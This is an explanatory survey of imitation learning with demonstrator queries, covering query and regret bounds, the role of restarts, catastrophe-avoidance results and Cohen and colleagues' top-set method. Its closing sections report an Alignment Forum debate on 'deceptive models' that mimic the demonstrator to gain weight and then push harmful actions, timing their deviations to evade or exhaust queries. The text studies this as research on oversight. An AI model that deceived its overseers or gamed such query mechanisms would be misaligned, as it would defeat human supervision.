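In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's labels are noisy. Their learner queries the demonstrator when its predicted margin is small compared with its remaining uncertainty.

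The rule is easiest to follow with two actions. Let f*(x) be the probability that the demonstrator answers "right" in state x minus the probability of "left", so that its sign gives the better action and its size is the margin. The learner has an estimate f̂(x). It also computes an uncertainty Δ(x), the largest difference at x between f̂ and any model in the class that still fits the earlier labels about as well. It asks if

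|f̂(x)| ≤ Δ(x).

Suppose f̂(x) is 0.4, which corresponds to a 70 per cent probability of "right". If Δ(x) is 0.3, the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so "right" is the better action and the learner doesn't ask. If Δ(x) is 0.5, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner asks. With high probability, f* is among the models that fit throughout the run, and then every action the learner takes without asking is the demonstrator's most probable one.

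The learner can still make mistakes in states where it asks for a label. In the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, the learner acts on its best guess before requesting the label, whereas a learner in the setting of Hanneke and colleagues can wait for the answer. Waiting would help less in the setting of Sekhari and colleagues because the label may be wrong.

Consider n single decisions without consequences for later states. Regret here means the expected number of times the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's answer, beyond what the best policy would incur. Let n_ε be the number of decisions with a margin of at most ε, E the eluder dimension at a scale proportional to ε, and |F| the number of models. Leaving out constants and logarithms of n and δ, Sekhari and colleagues prove that for every ε

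regret ≤ ε·n_ε + ln|F|/ε

queries ≤ n_ε + E·ln|F|/ε².

Both terms of the first bound come from wrong guesses. When the margin is at most ε, a wrong guess adds at most ε to the regret, which gives the first term. When the margin is larger, a wrong guess means that f̂ and f* have opposite signs, so they differ by at least the margin, and the guess adds at most (f̂ − f*)²/ε to the regret. The regression method keeps the sum of these squared errors over all queried states to about ln|F|, which gives the second term.

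The second bound uses the fact that f* differs from f̂ by at most Δ. If the learner asks, |f̂| is also at most Δ, so the margin is at most 2Δ. If it asks in a state with a margin above ε, then Δ must exceed ε/2. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen, because every such query narrows down the models that fit.

In the gauge example, a demonstrator whose margin is 0.8 at every level gives bounds of roughly 9 for regret and 11,000 for queries, since the logarithm of 1,001 is 6.9. At a margin of 0.2, the bounds rise to about 35 and 173,000. The eluder dimension of 1,000 affects only the query bound. Even with a noisy demonstrator, the learner makes few mistakes on the gauge, and nearly all the difficulty is in knowing when it can stop asking.

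Sekhari and colleagues also prove that a factor like this is unavoidable. Any learner with low regret needs on the order of s/m² queries on some problem with margin m, where s is a version of the star number for scores. For a million decisions, there is a class of only 1,000 models on which any learner that makes fewer than 1,000 queries has regret of at least 1,000 in some case.

If the states are drawn independently from one distribution with Tsybakov noise, the number of queries over n decisions grows like n^(2/(ρ+2)), ignoring factors that depend on the class. For a million decisions, that is about 10,000 queries at ρ = 1 and 1,000 at ρ = 2.

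To handle whole episodes of T steps, the learner fits a separate model for each step. If the margin always exceeds ε on the path of the demonstrator's most probable actions, the total regret over all episodes is at most of order T²·ln|F|/ε², and the number of queries is at most E times that bound. With T = 100, 1,000 models per step and a margin of 0.8, the regret bound is about 108,000 points, so reaching an average regret of 1 point per episode takes about 108,000 episodes. If E is 20, the query bound is over 2 million labels. The passive count for a perfect demonstrator was 115,000, so the guarantee is attractive mainly where the noise rules out learning from recordings.

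The setting extends to several demonstrators with different strengths, such as motorway, city and off-road driving. The learner asks all of them and imitates a combination of their answers, for example the majority choice among those with a large margin in the current state. In tests on cart-pole, this did better than an earlier method for learning from several demonstrators. The query bound is a sum with one term per demonstrator.

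Some demonstrators only say whether the learner's action was the one they would have chosen. With more than two actions, a "no" doesn't reveal which one they would have chosen, and the regret bound either depends on the eluder dimension or grows with the square root of n. The bound is again free of the eluder dimension if the learner can ask about a second action without carrying it out. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives similar bounds for demonstrators who say which of two actions is better.

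The margin rule has a weakness, which is reflected in the term n_ε. Where the demonstrator is equally likely to give either answer, f* is zero, and the learner keeps asking however much data it has. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and avoids it by letting the classifier decline to answer where the two labels are almost equally likely. A learner that has to act can't decline, but it could pick one of the two actions without asking. This is sensible when both actions are fine, as when a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, but less so when the demonstrator is split because the situation is hard.

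### The price of making no mistakes

Allowing even one mistake can save most of the questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks and then use the second to try the floors you last skipped, one by one.

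The learner counts how many surviving policies choose each action. With one mistake allowed and |H| policies, it answers "I don't know" if the minority has at least √|H| members, and otherwise goes with the majority. Until it makes a mistake, each "I don't know" removes at least √|H| policies. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| policies, and the learner then stops guessing. It therefore answers "I don't know" at most 2√|H| times, and a refinement lowers this bound to about √(2|H|). For k mistakes, the bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). The table applies these formulas to the 1,001 policies for the gauge, with levels in any order.

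| Mistakes allowed | Don't-knows in the worst case, at most about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

These figures assume that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, even when it guesses without asking. An imitator that doesn't ask usually doesn't find out that it was wrong, so one mistake can lead to many. Suppose the learner at the tank asks only at every 32nd level. It needs at most 31 queries on the way up, but it may run the pump for 31 levels too long before the demonstrator says "switch off". When the gauge next rises from the bottom, the learner can locate c exactly with at most 31 more queries, for a total of at most 62 instead of 1,000. Whether the reduction in queries justifies the risk depends on how much harm is done by filling the tank 31 levels above the limit.

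*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, studies learners that see labels only when they abstain. The learners aim to make few mistakes without abstaining much more often than the best error-free rule in hindsight. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021) examines the trade-off between mistakes and queries when examples are drawn independently.

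It also matters which mistakes the learner makes. If the demonstrator reacts in exactly one of a million states, a learner that is allowed no mistakes may have to ask in nearly all of them, while one that is allowed a single mistake can assume "don't react" everywhere until it is wrong. Under the formula, allowing that mistake greatly reduces the number of queries, but the learner then fails to react in the only state where it needed to.

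Other mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose the demonstrator shuts down a machine whenever any of certain warning lights is on, and the learner doesn't know which of 100 lights matter. In a method by Sayedi and colleagues, the learner shuts the machine down if a light known to matter is on, and lets it run if every light that is on is known to be irrelevant. Otherwise, it asks if exactly one undecided light is on, and shuts the machine down without asking if two or more are. If that shutdown proves needless, none of those lights matters, and the learner can rule them all out. Twice the number of mistakes plus the number of questions is then at most 100, and every mistake is a needless shutdown. If no mistakes are allowed, classes of rules like this can require exponentially many questions.

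Forbidding all mistakes therefore seems worth the extra queries mainly when the policy class is small, or when the learner can't tell harmless errors from disastrous ones. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the class contains the demonstrator's policy. A larger class is more likely to contain it, but adding policies often raises the eluder dimension and never lowers it.

Writers on AI safety are interested in such predictors because some errors could be disastrous. *Reliable prediction*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that covered AI alignment, argues that most settings in learning theory give bounds too weak for high-stakes use, where new data may not resemble the training data and one wrong prediction can be catastrophic. Its example is a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts people's answers to yes-or-no questions. The goal is to use the system's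 predictions where they are reliable, ask the people themselves everywhere else, and add their answers to the training data.

That is close to the KWIK requirement, which is hard to meet. Results on the eluder dimension show that if the system must never be wrong, no finite number of questions is enough in every environment for an infinite class of predictors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore allows some mistakes. A finite Littlestone dimension is then sufficient, as is a finite VC dimension if the states are not too concentrated.

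## What restarts contribute and what fails without them

A reliable learner can manage without restarts because it never leaves the demonstrator's path, but the label counts for cloning, DAgger and RAIL all depend on restarts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that existing formal work on imitation deals with repeated episodes of fixed length. In their example, the environment restarts if a learner that drives gets a new car whenever it crashes or becomes hopelessly lost. The earlier guarantees no longer apply if the learner has only one car, because its environment doesn't restart.

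Restarts make episodes independent, let the learner sample its own states repeatedly, limit the loss from one mistake, and allow training to end before the learner's performance counts. Each of these supports a different step of the proofs, and that step fails without it.

### Independent episodes

The episode-level count for cloning multiplies the chances that a wrong policy agrees with the demonstrator in each recorded episode. This is valid only because each episode starts afresh, with nothing carried over from the one before. In the example with 1,000 policies, those that match the demonstrator in all n recorded episodes depart from it in at most a fraction 11.5/n of new ones. A single long run counts as one episode however many labels it contains, so the bound is 11.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

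Suppose the learner has only one car, with brakes that are new at first and worn later. Recordings from many cars would include both new and worn brakes. But the learner can't tell from a million labels collected in its one car's first year how the demonstrator drives with worn brakes, although it will eventually have to drive with them itself. One long run can replace many episodes if past events soon stop affecting the environment, as when a car laps a circuit, but a proof then has to assume this.

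The 2/n argument for CAL also fails, because it assumes that every order of the draws is equally likely. The example of the gauge that only rises shows how many more queries a bad order can require.

### Fresh samples of the learner's own states

RAIL draws each state from a separate run of its previous policy, which took about 16 million runs per round for the lean thresholds. Without restarts, there is only one run. Once the bicycle falls, every later policy has to start with it on the ground.

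Without restarts, the learner passes through one start state and never returns. The induction in RAIL's proof therefore fails at its first step, where Judah and colleagues rely on every policy having the same distribution of start states.

In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the learner can also return to the state it has just left. This is a weaker ability than returning to any visited state, and much weaker than trying any action in any state, but it still greatly reduces the number of labels. The learner also sees rewards, and it tries each action many times in the same state to measure the average result. It queries the demonstrator only when no action fits its current estimate of the demonstrator's value function. If that function is linear in d known features, the number of queries is roughly proportional to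 d and does not depend on the horizon.

However, the number of trials grows with the fifth power of the horizon. The trials also include actions that may be fatal, and a driver with one car cannot undo even one step.

The best states to restart from can depend on the policy class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that restart in states from the demonstrator's own episodes. If no policy in the class matches the demonstrator, the learner may be unable to continue from those states as the demonstrator did. In the paper's experiments, restarting from other states worked better.

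### A limit on the loss from one mistake

Restarts cap the loss from a departure at T, the length of one episode. Without them, T is the length of the learner's whole working life, and errors must be very rare for cloning's bound of ε′T² to stay small relative to the reward. To keep the bound within 1 per cent of the reward, the learner may choose one wrong action in 10,000 if T is 100, but only one in 100 million if T is a million.

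Restarts also give the learner another try. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example in which only one action in the start state is valid, and any other leads to a "cemetery state" where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose there are 20 actions and episodes last 100 steps. A learner that tries the actions one by one in random order ruins 9.5 episodes on average, losing 950 points, and makes no mistakes afterwards. The paper's lower bound implies that no learner without help can guarantee an expected loss below 500 points over 20 or more episodes. Without restarts, the learner has only one attempt and a 95 per cent chance of ending up in the cemetery state permanently.

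*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* reduces the problem to two actions and calls it "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If Heaven earns 1 point per step from step 2 onwards and Hell earns 0, the learner's expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2 in the version of the problem where the action it is more likely to choose leads to Hell. Avoiding unfamiliar actions doesn't help, because both are unfamiliar.

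A learner that can restart would lose at most one episode finding out which action is right. If a demonstrator is available, a single label is enough, as long as the learner asks before it acts. But in a larger environment, the learner may pass through thousands of harmless states before the decisive one, with no sign that this state is different.

### A training phase that ends

The regret bounds for cloning and RAIL apply only to the policy that training returns, so RAIL can crash the simulated bicycle throughout its early rounds without adding to its regret. Firouzkouhi and colleagues also use a training phase that ends when the learner has used up a budget of queries or steps. If the environment never restarts, the agent cannot start over after a crash during training, so its performance has to count from the first step.

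A training phase that ends also helps only if later states resemble the training states. Restarts ensure this as long as the start states and the environment stay the same. Cohen and colleagues object that separating training from deployment assumes that what the learner encounters won't change much. A driving agent may meet its first icy road the day after training ends, however long the training lasted. A learner without restarts therefore has to remain able to query the demonstrator, and the realistic aim is for its queries to become steadily rarer.

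### Two ways of measuring regret

The regret defined for the bicycle compares the demonstrator's run with a separate run by the learner from the same start state. If the demonstrator goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1. Another common measure uses only the learner's run and calculates, in each state, how much more the reference policy would have earned from there. Every action in Hell earns the same, so this regret is zero from step 2 onwards, and the learner counts as successful even though its first action left it stuck in Hell.

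*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* separates the two kinds of loss. Let A be the demonstrator's total reward on its own run, B the total that the demonstrator's actions would earn in the states on the learner's run, each counted for one step only, and C the learner's total. Then, taking averages over runs,

regret = A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The difference A − B is the *state-based regret*, which measures how much worse the learner's states are. B − C is the *action-based regret*, the loss from choosing worse actions in those states.

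Suppose a bicycle learner makes a fatal mistake at step 290 and hits the ground after step 300, while the demonstrator rides for all 1,000 steps. The bicycle is still upright at step 290, so the fatal action earns 1 point, as the demonstrator's action would have. After the fall, no action earns points. The action-based regret is therefore 0, while the state-based regret is 1,000 − 300 = 700.

DAgger also counts errors on the states the learner itself visits, but its guarantee multiplies them by a factor u, the loss from a single mistake, which covers the part of the loss that depends on the state. Without restarts, u can be as large as all the reward the learner would have earned in the rest of its lifetime.

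A learner without help can keep regret low if regret is measured only on the learner's own states. In Heaven or Hell, no such learner can guarantee low regret against a separate run. Regret on the learner's own states can be kept low there because it leaves out the only decision that matters.

### Restarting, recoverable, communicating, simulable

Researchers use several assumptions to exclude problems like Heaven or Hell, and four of them are easy to confuse:

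- A task is *restarting* if every run begins at a fresh start state.
- It is *recoverable* if the demonstrator can repair any wrong action at little loss.
- It is *communicating* if some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- It is *simulable* if a program can produce realistic runs of it.

The table gives examples. For tasks that restart, the columns for recoverable and communicating refer to a single episode.

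| Task | Restarting | Recoverable | Communicating | Simulable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated bicycle | yes | no | no | yes |
| Driving in real traffic, with a new car after each crash | yes | no | no | roughly |
| Sorting letters that pass once on a belt | no | yes | no | roughly |
| Driving a lorry on a mapped motorway with exits 50 km apart | no | no | yes | yes |
| A peg-solitaire puzzle, with one attempt for a prize | no | no | no | yes |

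A sorter that puts a letter in the wrong bin permanently loses that letter but no others. A lorry that misses its exit can still reach every town, but it may miss its delivery.

Recoverability limits the loss from a mistake only if the demonstrator is available to correct it, since the learner may not know how. In a communicating environment, the learner can always get back to an earlier state, but it may not find the way or may need longer than the run lasts. Neither recoverability nor a communicating environment makes the learner's states independent.

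Prior knowledge can also prevent catastrophes. Some safe learning methods start with a list of the actions that cause them. Others start with a policy known to be safe, though these methods often assume restarts as well. Asking a demonstrator for help is useful when nobody can supply such knowledge in advance.

### Training in a simulator

When the real task cannot restart, the learner can train in a simulator that can. Cohen and colleagues accept that this works if the simulation is accurate enough. The puzzle in the table is an ideal case because the learner can practise on an exact copy any number of times before its one attempt.

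The longer the real run, the more accurate the simulator must be. Suppose that at each step of the demonstrator's run, the simulator has at most an η chance of producing a different next state from the real environment. Over T steps, the simulated and real runs differ with probability at most Tη, and a difference can lose the learner up to T points. The simulator's errors therefore add at most T²η to the regret. This is cloning's bound with η in place of the error rate, so over a long run the simulator must be as accurate as a cloned policy would have to be. The simulated episodes must also be as long as the real run, or the guarantee will not cover the later part of that run.

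These are worst-case figures, and many simulator errors are harmless. But irreversible mistakes may well occur in rare situations, where a simulator is likely to be least accurate because its builders had little data.

Some tasks can't be simulated. Cohen and colleagues imagine a learner that imitates a sales representative at a software company, writing emails to potential clients. The learner can't restart a relationship with a client who has taken offence, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients might need. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* makes a similar point about laboratory training, where all errors are recoverable. A sufficiently general agent will meet real-world situations that the laboratory didn't include, and models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

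### An interval too narrow to find

A learner that cannot rely on restarts or a simulator can still ask the demonstrator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that a small policy class is not enough to make asking safe, even if the states are spread as evenly as possible.

In this model, the reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these rewards, so if any reward is zero, that probability is zero too. The learner never sees the rewards and learns only from labels. The number of queries has to be *sublinear*, meaning that the share of steps with a query falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

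In the impossibility proof, each state is a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The demonstrator chooses action 1 inside some interval and action 0 outside it. The class of such policies has VC dimension 2. The reward is 1 if the learner matches the demonstrator and 0 otherwise, so any mistake loses the reward.

Suppose the run lasts T = 1,000,000 steps and the learner may make g = 10,000 queries. The proof proceeds as follows:

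1. Divide the line into f = √((g + 1)T) equal sections, about 100,000 here, and let the demonstrator's interval be one of them, chosen at random.
2. A query in any other section returns "0" and rules out only that section. With 10,000 queries, the learner therefore has at most about a 10 per cent chance of finding the interval.
3. The run visits each section 10 times on average, so it will almost certainly enter the interval.
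4. If the learner hasn't found the interval and always chooses 0 in sections where it hasn't asked, it makes a fatal mistake on its first visit. If it ever chooses 1 in such a section, it is right with a probability of only about 1 in 90,000.

The learner therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the demonstrator never causes one. The number of sections grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of steps. As T grows, the learner's chance of finding the interval falls towards zero, the run becomes even more certain to enter it, and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

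This learning problem is easy by ordinary standards, because a policy that always chooses 0 is wrong on only about 10 of the million steps, an accuracy of 99.999 per cent. The states are also independent, so the learner keeps one of the benefits of restarts. But nothing limits the loss from a mistake, and the learner has no chance to make mistakes before they count.

The construction uses the narrow band on which CAL failed, but the band shrinks as the run gets longer. Not every class of finite VC dimension fails. If the demonstrator's policy is a single threshold and the states are drawn in the same way, a learner that asks for a label only when the thresholds consistent with the labels so far disagree never makes a mistake and needs about 29 labels on average over a million steps.

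The proof also requires that knowledge does not carry over between similar states: action 0 is perfectly safe just outside the hidden interval but fatal just inside it. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an action the demonstrator takes in one state is almost as safe in a nearby state. Suppose the added risk is at most the distance between the two states. Every point in the hidden interval is within 1/200,000 of its edge, so choosing 0 there adds a risk of at most 1 in 200,000 per visit. Ten visits then add at most 0.005 per cent, instead of making catastrophe certain.

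This assumption isn't enough either. In a second construction, every section has its own correct action, independent of the others, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. A wrong action adds no risk at the edges of a section and at most 1/(2f) in the middle. But if the run visits each section 100 times on average and the learner can ask in only a few of them, it will guess wrong in about half of the rest. These risks add up, and the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

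## Imitation without restarts by underestimating the demonstrator

The hidden-interval proof depends on an interval that gets narrower as the run gets longer. If the demonstrator's policy stays the same, a learner that asks on its first visit to each section will eventually find the interval and never need to ask again. With 100,000 sections, this takes about 50,000 queries on average, which is a tiny fraction of the steps in a long enough run.

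Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a much wider range of demonstrators. They present it as the first formal result on imitation in an environment that does not restart. The demonstrator may act partly at random, its policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the environment can be of any kind. The main restriction is that the learner must start with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's.

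### The lowest plausible probability

Each candidate on the list is a *model* of the demonstrator, with a prior weight for how plausible it is at the start. The weights add up to 1. When the demonstrator answers a query, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. These new weights are called posterior weights. When the learner acts without asking, the weights stay the same, because its own action gives no evidence about the demonstrator.

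At each step, the learner does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. Put a model in the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer fixes α, a number between 0 and 1, in advance.
3. For each action a, find m(a), the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a.
4. Take action a without asking with probability m(a). With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ m(a), query the demonstrator and take the action in the answer.

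The top set never contains more than 1/α models, because the n-th heaviest model has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. A smaller α adds less plausible models to the set, which lowers the minimum probabilities and makes the agent query more often.

If every model is deterministic, the learner acts when all models in the top set agree and asks when they don't. This is the version-space rule, restricted to the top set. The learner needs the more general rule when demonstrators are randomised, because a single answer seldom rules a model out completely.

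Suppose the learner imitates a sales representative, and a client sends a difficult question. The learner can reply by email, phone the client or pass the question to a manager. Two models remain, and α is 0.1.

| | Posterior weight | Email | Phone | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Learner, without asking | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

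Model B has 30 per cent of the combined weight, so it is in the top set. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.7, so the learner queries with probability 0.3.

If model A is correct, the learner's total probability is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 for emailing, 0.19 for phoning, and 0.13 for the manager. The last figure is 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.1. As long as the correct model is in the top set, the probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's.

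Suppose the learner asks and the demonstrator phones. The weights become 0.875 for A and 0.125 for B. A second answer of the same kind, with each model predicting as before, reduces B's weight below 0.05, and B drops out of the top set. The learner then copies A exactly and never asks again. If B was correct, the mistake is permanent, because the weights can't change without queries.

### The five theorems

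Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of actions. Most of the theorems use the quantity

S = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Theorem 1 says that queries become rarer. If θ_t is the query probability at step t, the expected value of

θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …

is at most S, however long the run lasts. The query probability must therefore tend to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. If θ_t were t^(−0.4), for instance, the cubes would add up to about 5.6, while the learner would make about 6,600 queries in the first million steps and continue to ask forever. In general, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most S^(1/3)·t^(2/3).

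The proof starts from a mixture of the models with the most posterior weight, each weighted by its posterior. The mixture's total squared error is finite. A model with at least a share α of the mixture's weight can't keep making large errors without making the mixture wrong too, so its total squared error is at most of order 1/α² times the mixture's. There are at most 1/α such models, which gives the factor 1/α³. The theorem bounds cubes instead of squares because the learner sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries, which adds another factor of θ.

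Theorem 2 says that the true policy stays in the top set throughout the run with probability at least

1 − α/w.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, whose expected value never rises. In the example with A correct, the inverse is 1/0.7, or 1.43, before the query, and its average over the three possible answers is also 1.43. If the true policy's prior weight is w, the inverse starts at 1/w and so has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α. If B is correct and its prior weight is 0.3, setting α to 0.1 limits the chance of losing the true policy to one in three, and setting α to 0.003 limits it to 1 per cent.

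The other three theorems cover the case where the true policy does stay in the top set. Each minimum m(a) is then at most the demonstrator's probability π⋆(a), and the shortfalls add up to θ. In the example they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Theorem 3 follows almost directly. The expected sum over all steps of

(Σ_a |m(a) − π⋆(a)|)³

is at most S/(1 − α/w), so the learner's probabilities of acting without asking converge to the demonstrator's.

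Theorem 4 compares whole runs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, a run of the learner contains that the learner produced it and not the demonstrator. Over the first t steps, the divergence is at most

S^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

This grows more slowly than t, so the evidence per step tends to zero, although the total may grow without limit. The theorem also requires the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", meaning that they respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who finds out that a program writes the emails may violate this condition.

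Theorem 5 concerns events that someone wants to avoid. Suppose an event would happen within t steps with probability p if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens with the learner in charge, while the true policy stays in the top set, is at most

t²S / (ln(t²S/(27p)) − 3·ln ln(1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3)/3))³.

At each step, the learner raises the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1 + θ, and these factors multiply over a whole run. But Theorem 1 limits only the average amount of querying, so the bad event might happen in exactly those rare runs with many queries. Because the bound covers this case, it falls very slowly as p shrinks, roughly with the cube of ln(1/p).

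Theorem 5 assumes no limit on how bad the event is, whereas the bounds for cloning and RAIL assume that a departure loses at most T. Cohen and colleagues consider this important because people may have an extremely good reason to keep some events extremely rare. While the true policy is in the top set, the learner never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, so if p is zero, the event can't happen.

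### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic look. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. The learner can choose any of the 16 combinations of answers or do nothing, so it has 17 actions.

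A client leaves for good once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. Recommending a single restaurant without a star is enough to lose a client who always wants a starred restaurant.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner averaged about 487 queries over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client ever left. Clients ask for a restaurant in about three of every eight steps, so the learner handled about 96 per cent of requests alone.

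The posterior after 1,000 steps of one run shows how cautious this setting is. For one combination of features, the leading model gave a probability of 0.22, but the learner used 0.11. That value came from a model that was about four million times less plausible than the leading model but still well above the cut-off.

If all models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 bounds the sum of cubed probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the same settings. That sum can't exceed 32,768 over a run of that length, and it was at most about 487 on average here. The bound on the number of queries falls below one per step only after 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

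A simple estimate comes much closer. When the agent is telling a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3, each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 2, and two answers in three shift them the right way, for a net gain of one doubling per three answers. Odds of 10¹⁴ to 1 take about 46.5 doublings, which is 140 answers per client, or 420 in all. By this reasoning, lowering α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double the number of queries, while the theorem's bound would rise by a factor of 10⁴².

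Part of the looseness arises because the proof allows for 1/α models in the top set, or 10¹⁴, although there are only 531,441. Using the actual number still gives a bound of about 10⁴². The theorem therefore shows that querying declines, but it is useless for planning how much of a demonstrator's time to set aside.

Theorem 5 is equally loose here. Its bound falls below 1 per cent over the 32,768 steps only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 10 to the power of −10²⁰. In practice, this covers only events the demonstrator would never cause. For those, the guarantee is strong, because the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most about 5 in a billion.

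The travel agency is also an easy test. Requests arrive at random regardless of what the learner does, each client's preferences stay fixed, and the learner's list of candidate models includes the correct one. The experiment shows that the rule can keep the number of queries manageable, but apart from clients leaving, it includes few of the difficulties of an environment that doesn't restart.

### The list of models and the choice of α

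Cohen and colleagues assume that the true policy is on the list, which is a form of realizability. In theory this assumption can be very weak. The list could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. It would then include almost any demonstrator that a computer could imitate.

However, such a long list makes the prior weight w of the true policy extremely small. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound in Theorem 1 grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the demonstrator's policy needs a 1,000-bit program, w is around 2^(−1,000), and the bound exceeds 2^(4,000). A shorter list lowers the bound but is more likely to omit the demonstrator's policy.

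Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, because any computational model of a real demonstrator will be slightly wrong. They suggest that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a bad event, the learner may rarely cause it either, but they do not prove this.

They call the fourth-power dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it. As a partial remedy, they propose starting with a long run of queries and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each answer rules out models holding half of the current weight, the true policy's weight doubles every time, and a prior weight of one in a million rises to near certainty in about 20 answers. The remedy fails if most models nearly always agree with the demonstrator and each deviates at a different moment, since each answer then eliminates only one model.

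The designer must also choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of w, but say they can't offer general guidance on making that estimate. Choosing α below w means assuming that the true policy has a prior weight of at least α, and at most 1/α models can have that much weight. The learner is in effect choosing from a finite list of models, so its finite query count for deterministic demonstrators does not contradict the infinite eluder dimension of infinite classes.

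Setting α too high can be disastrous. Cohen presented the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the comments, Koen Holtman considered 10 billion equally plausible models that have all predicted the demonstrator perfectly. At the next step, every model except the correct one predicts an action that kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so the chance that it includes the correct one is one in a million, and the learner almost certainly takes the fatal action without asking. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes all the models, so the learner asks.

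Cohen replied that models are removed from the posterior once they turn out to be wrong. But Holtman pointed out that this can happen too late. After the demonstrator's death, every query returns no action, so the learner's posterior gradually shifts toward models in which the demonstrator does nothing.

### Queries that deceptive models could force

Holtman's example assumes that nearly all the wrong models fail at the same moment. If they fail at different moments, a cautious learner may have to ask the demonstrator repeatedly. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussed this at length because a list of all programs includes some that pursue goals of their own, which they called "deceptive models". Such a program might predict the demonstrator correctly for a long time, which raises its weight, and then predict a harmful action when the learner is likely to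 carry it out.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case with a deterministic demonstrator and N models, one of them correct. The learner faces N decisions. In one, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. In each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. Every decision looks like one model against N − 1, and the learner can't tell whether the lone model is the correct one, so it has to ask all N times. Christiano concluded that the number of queries can grow like 1/w, and guessed that for a realistic demonstrator w might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

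Cohen accepted the conclusion and noted that the proven bound is even worse, but considered the case unrealistic. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so the true policy would gain weight quickly until only deceptive models remained as serious rivals. The number of further queries would then depend on r, the deceptive models' combined weight divided by the true policy's weight.

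The two disagreed about how large r might be. Christiano argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the correct one to need 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one. Under a prior based on program length, r would then be around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Cohen expected the correct model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it, and removing the second part should leave a shorter program. Christiano answered that a part is not always shorter than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it as part of its own computation.

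They also disagreed about timing. Cohen thought that many deceptive models would make their false predictions at the same moments, when these have the largest effect, so a single query could expose all of them. Spreading the false predictions out would use up the demonstrator's patience, but no single model would gain by helping to do so. Christiano replied that a capable model would avoid moments when many others would fail, because their disagreement makes a query almost certain. He argued that if there are a billion such models and people will answer only a billion queries, some false predictions will go unqueried. Cohen answered that disagreement itself triggers the query, so this can't happen unless the operators get tired of answering and raise α.

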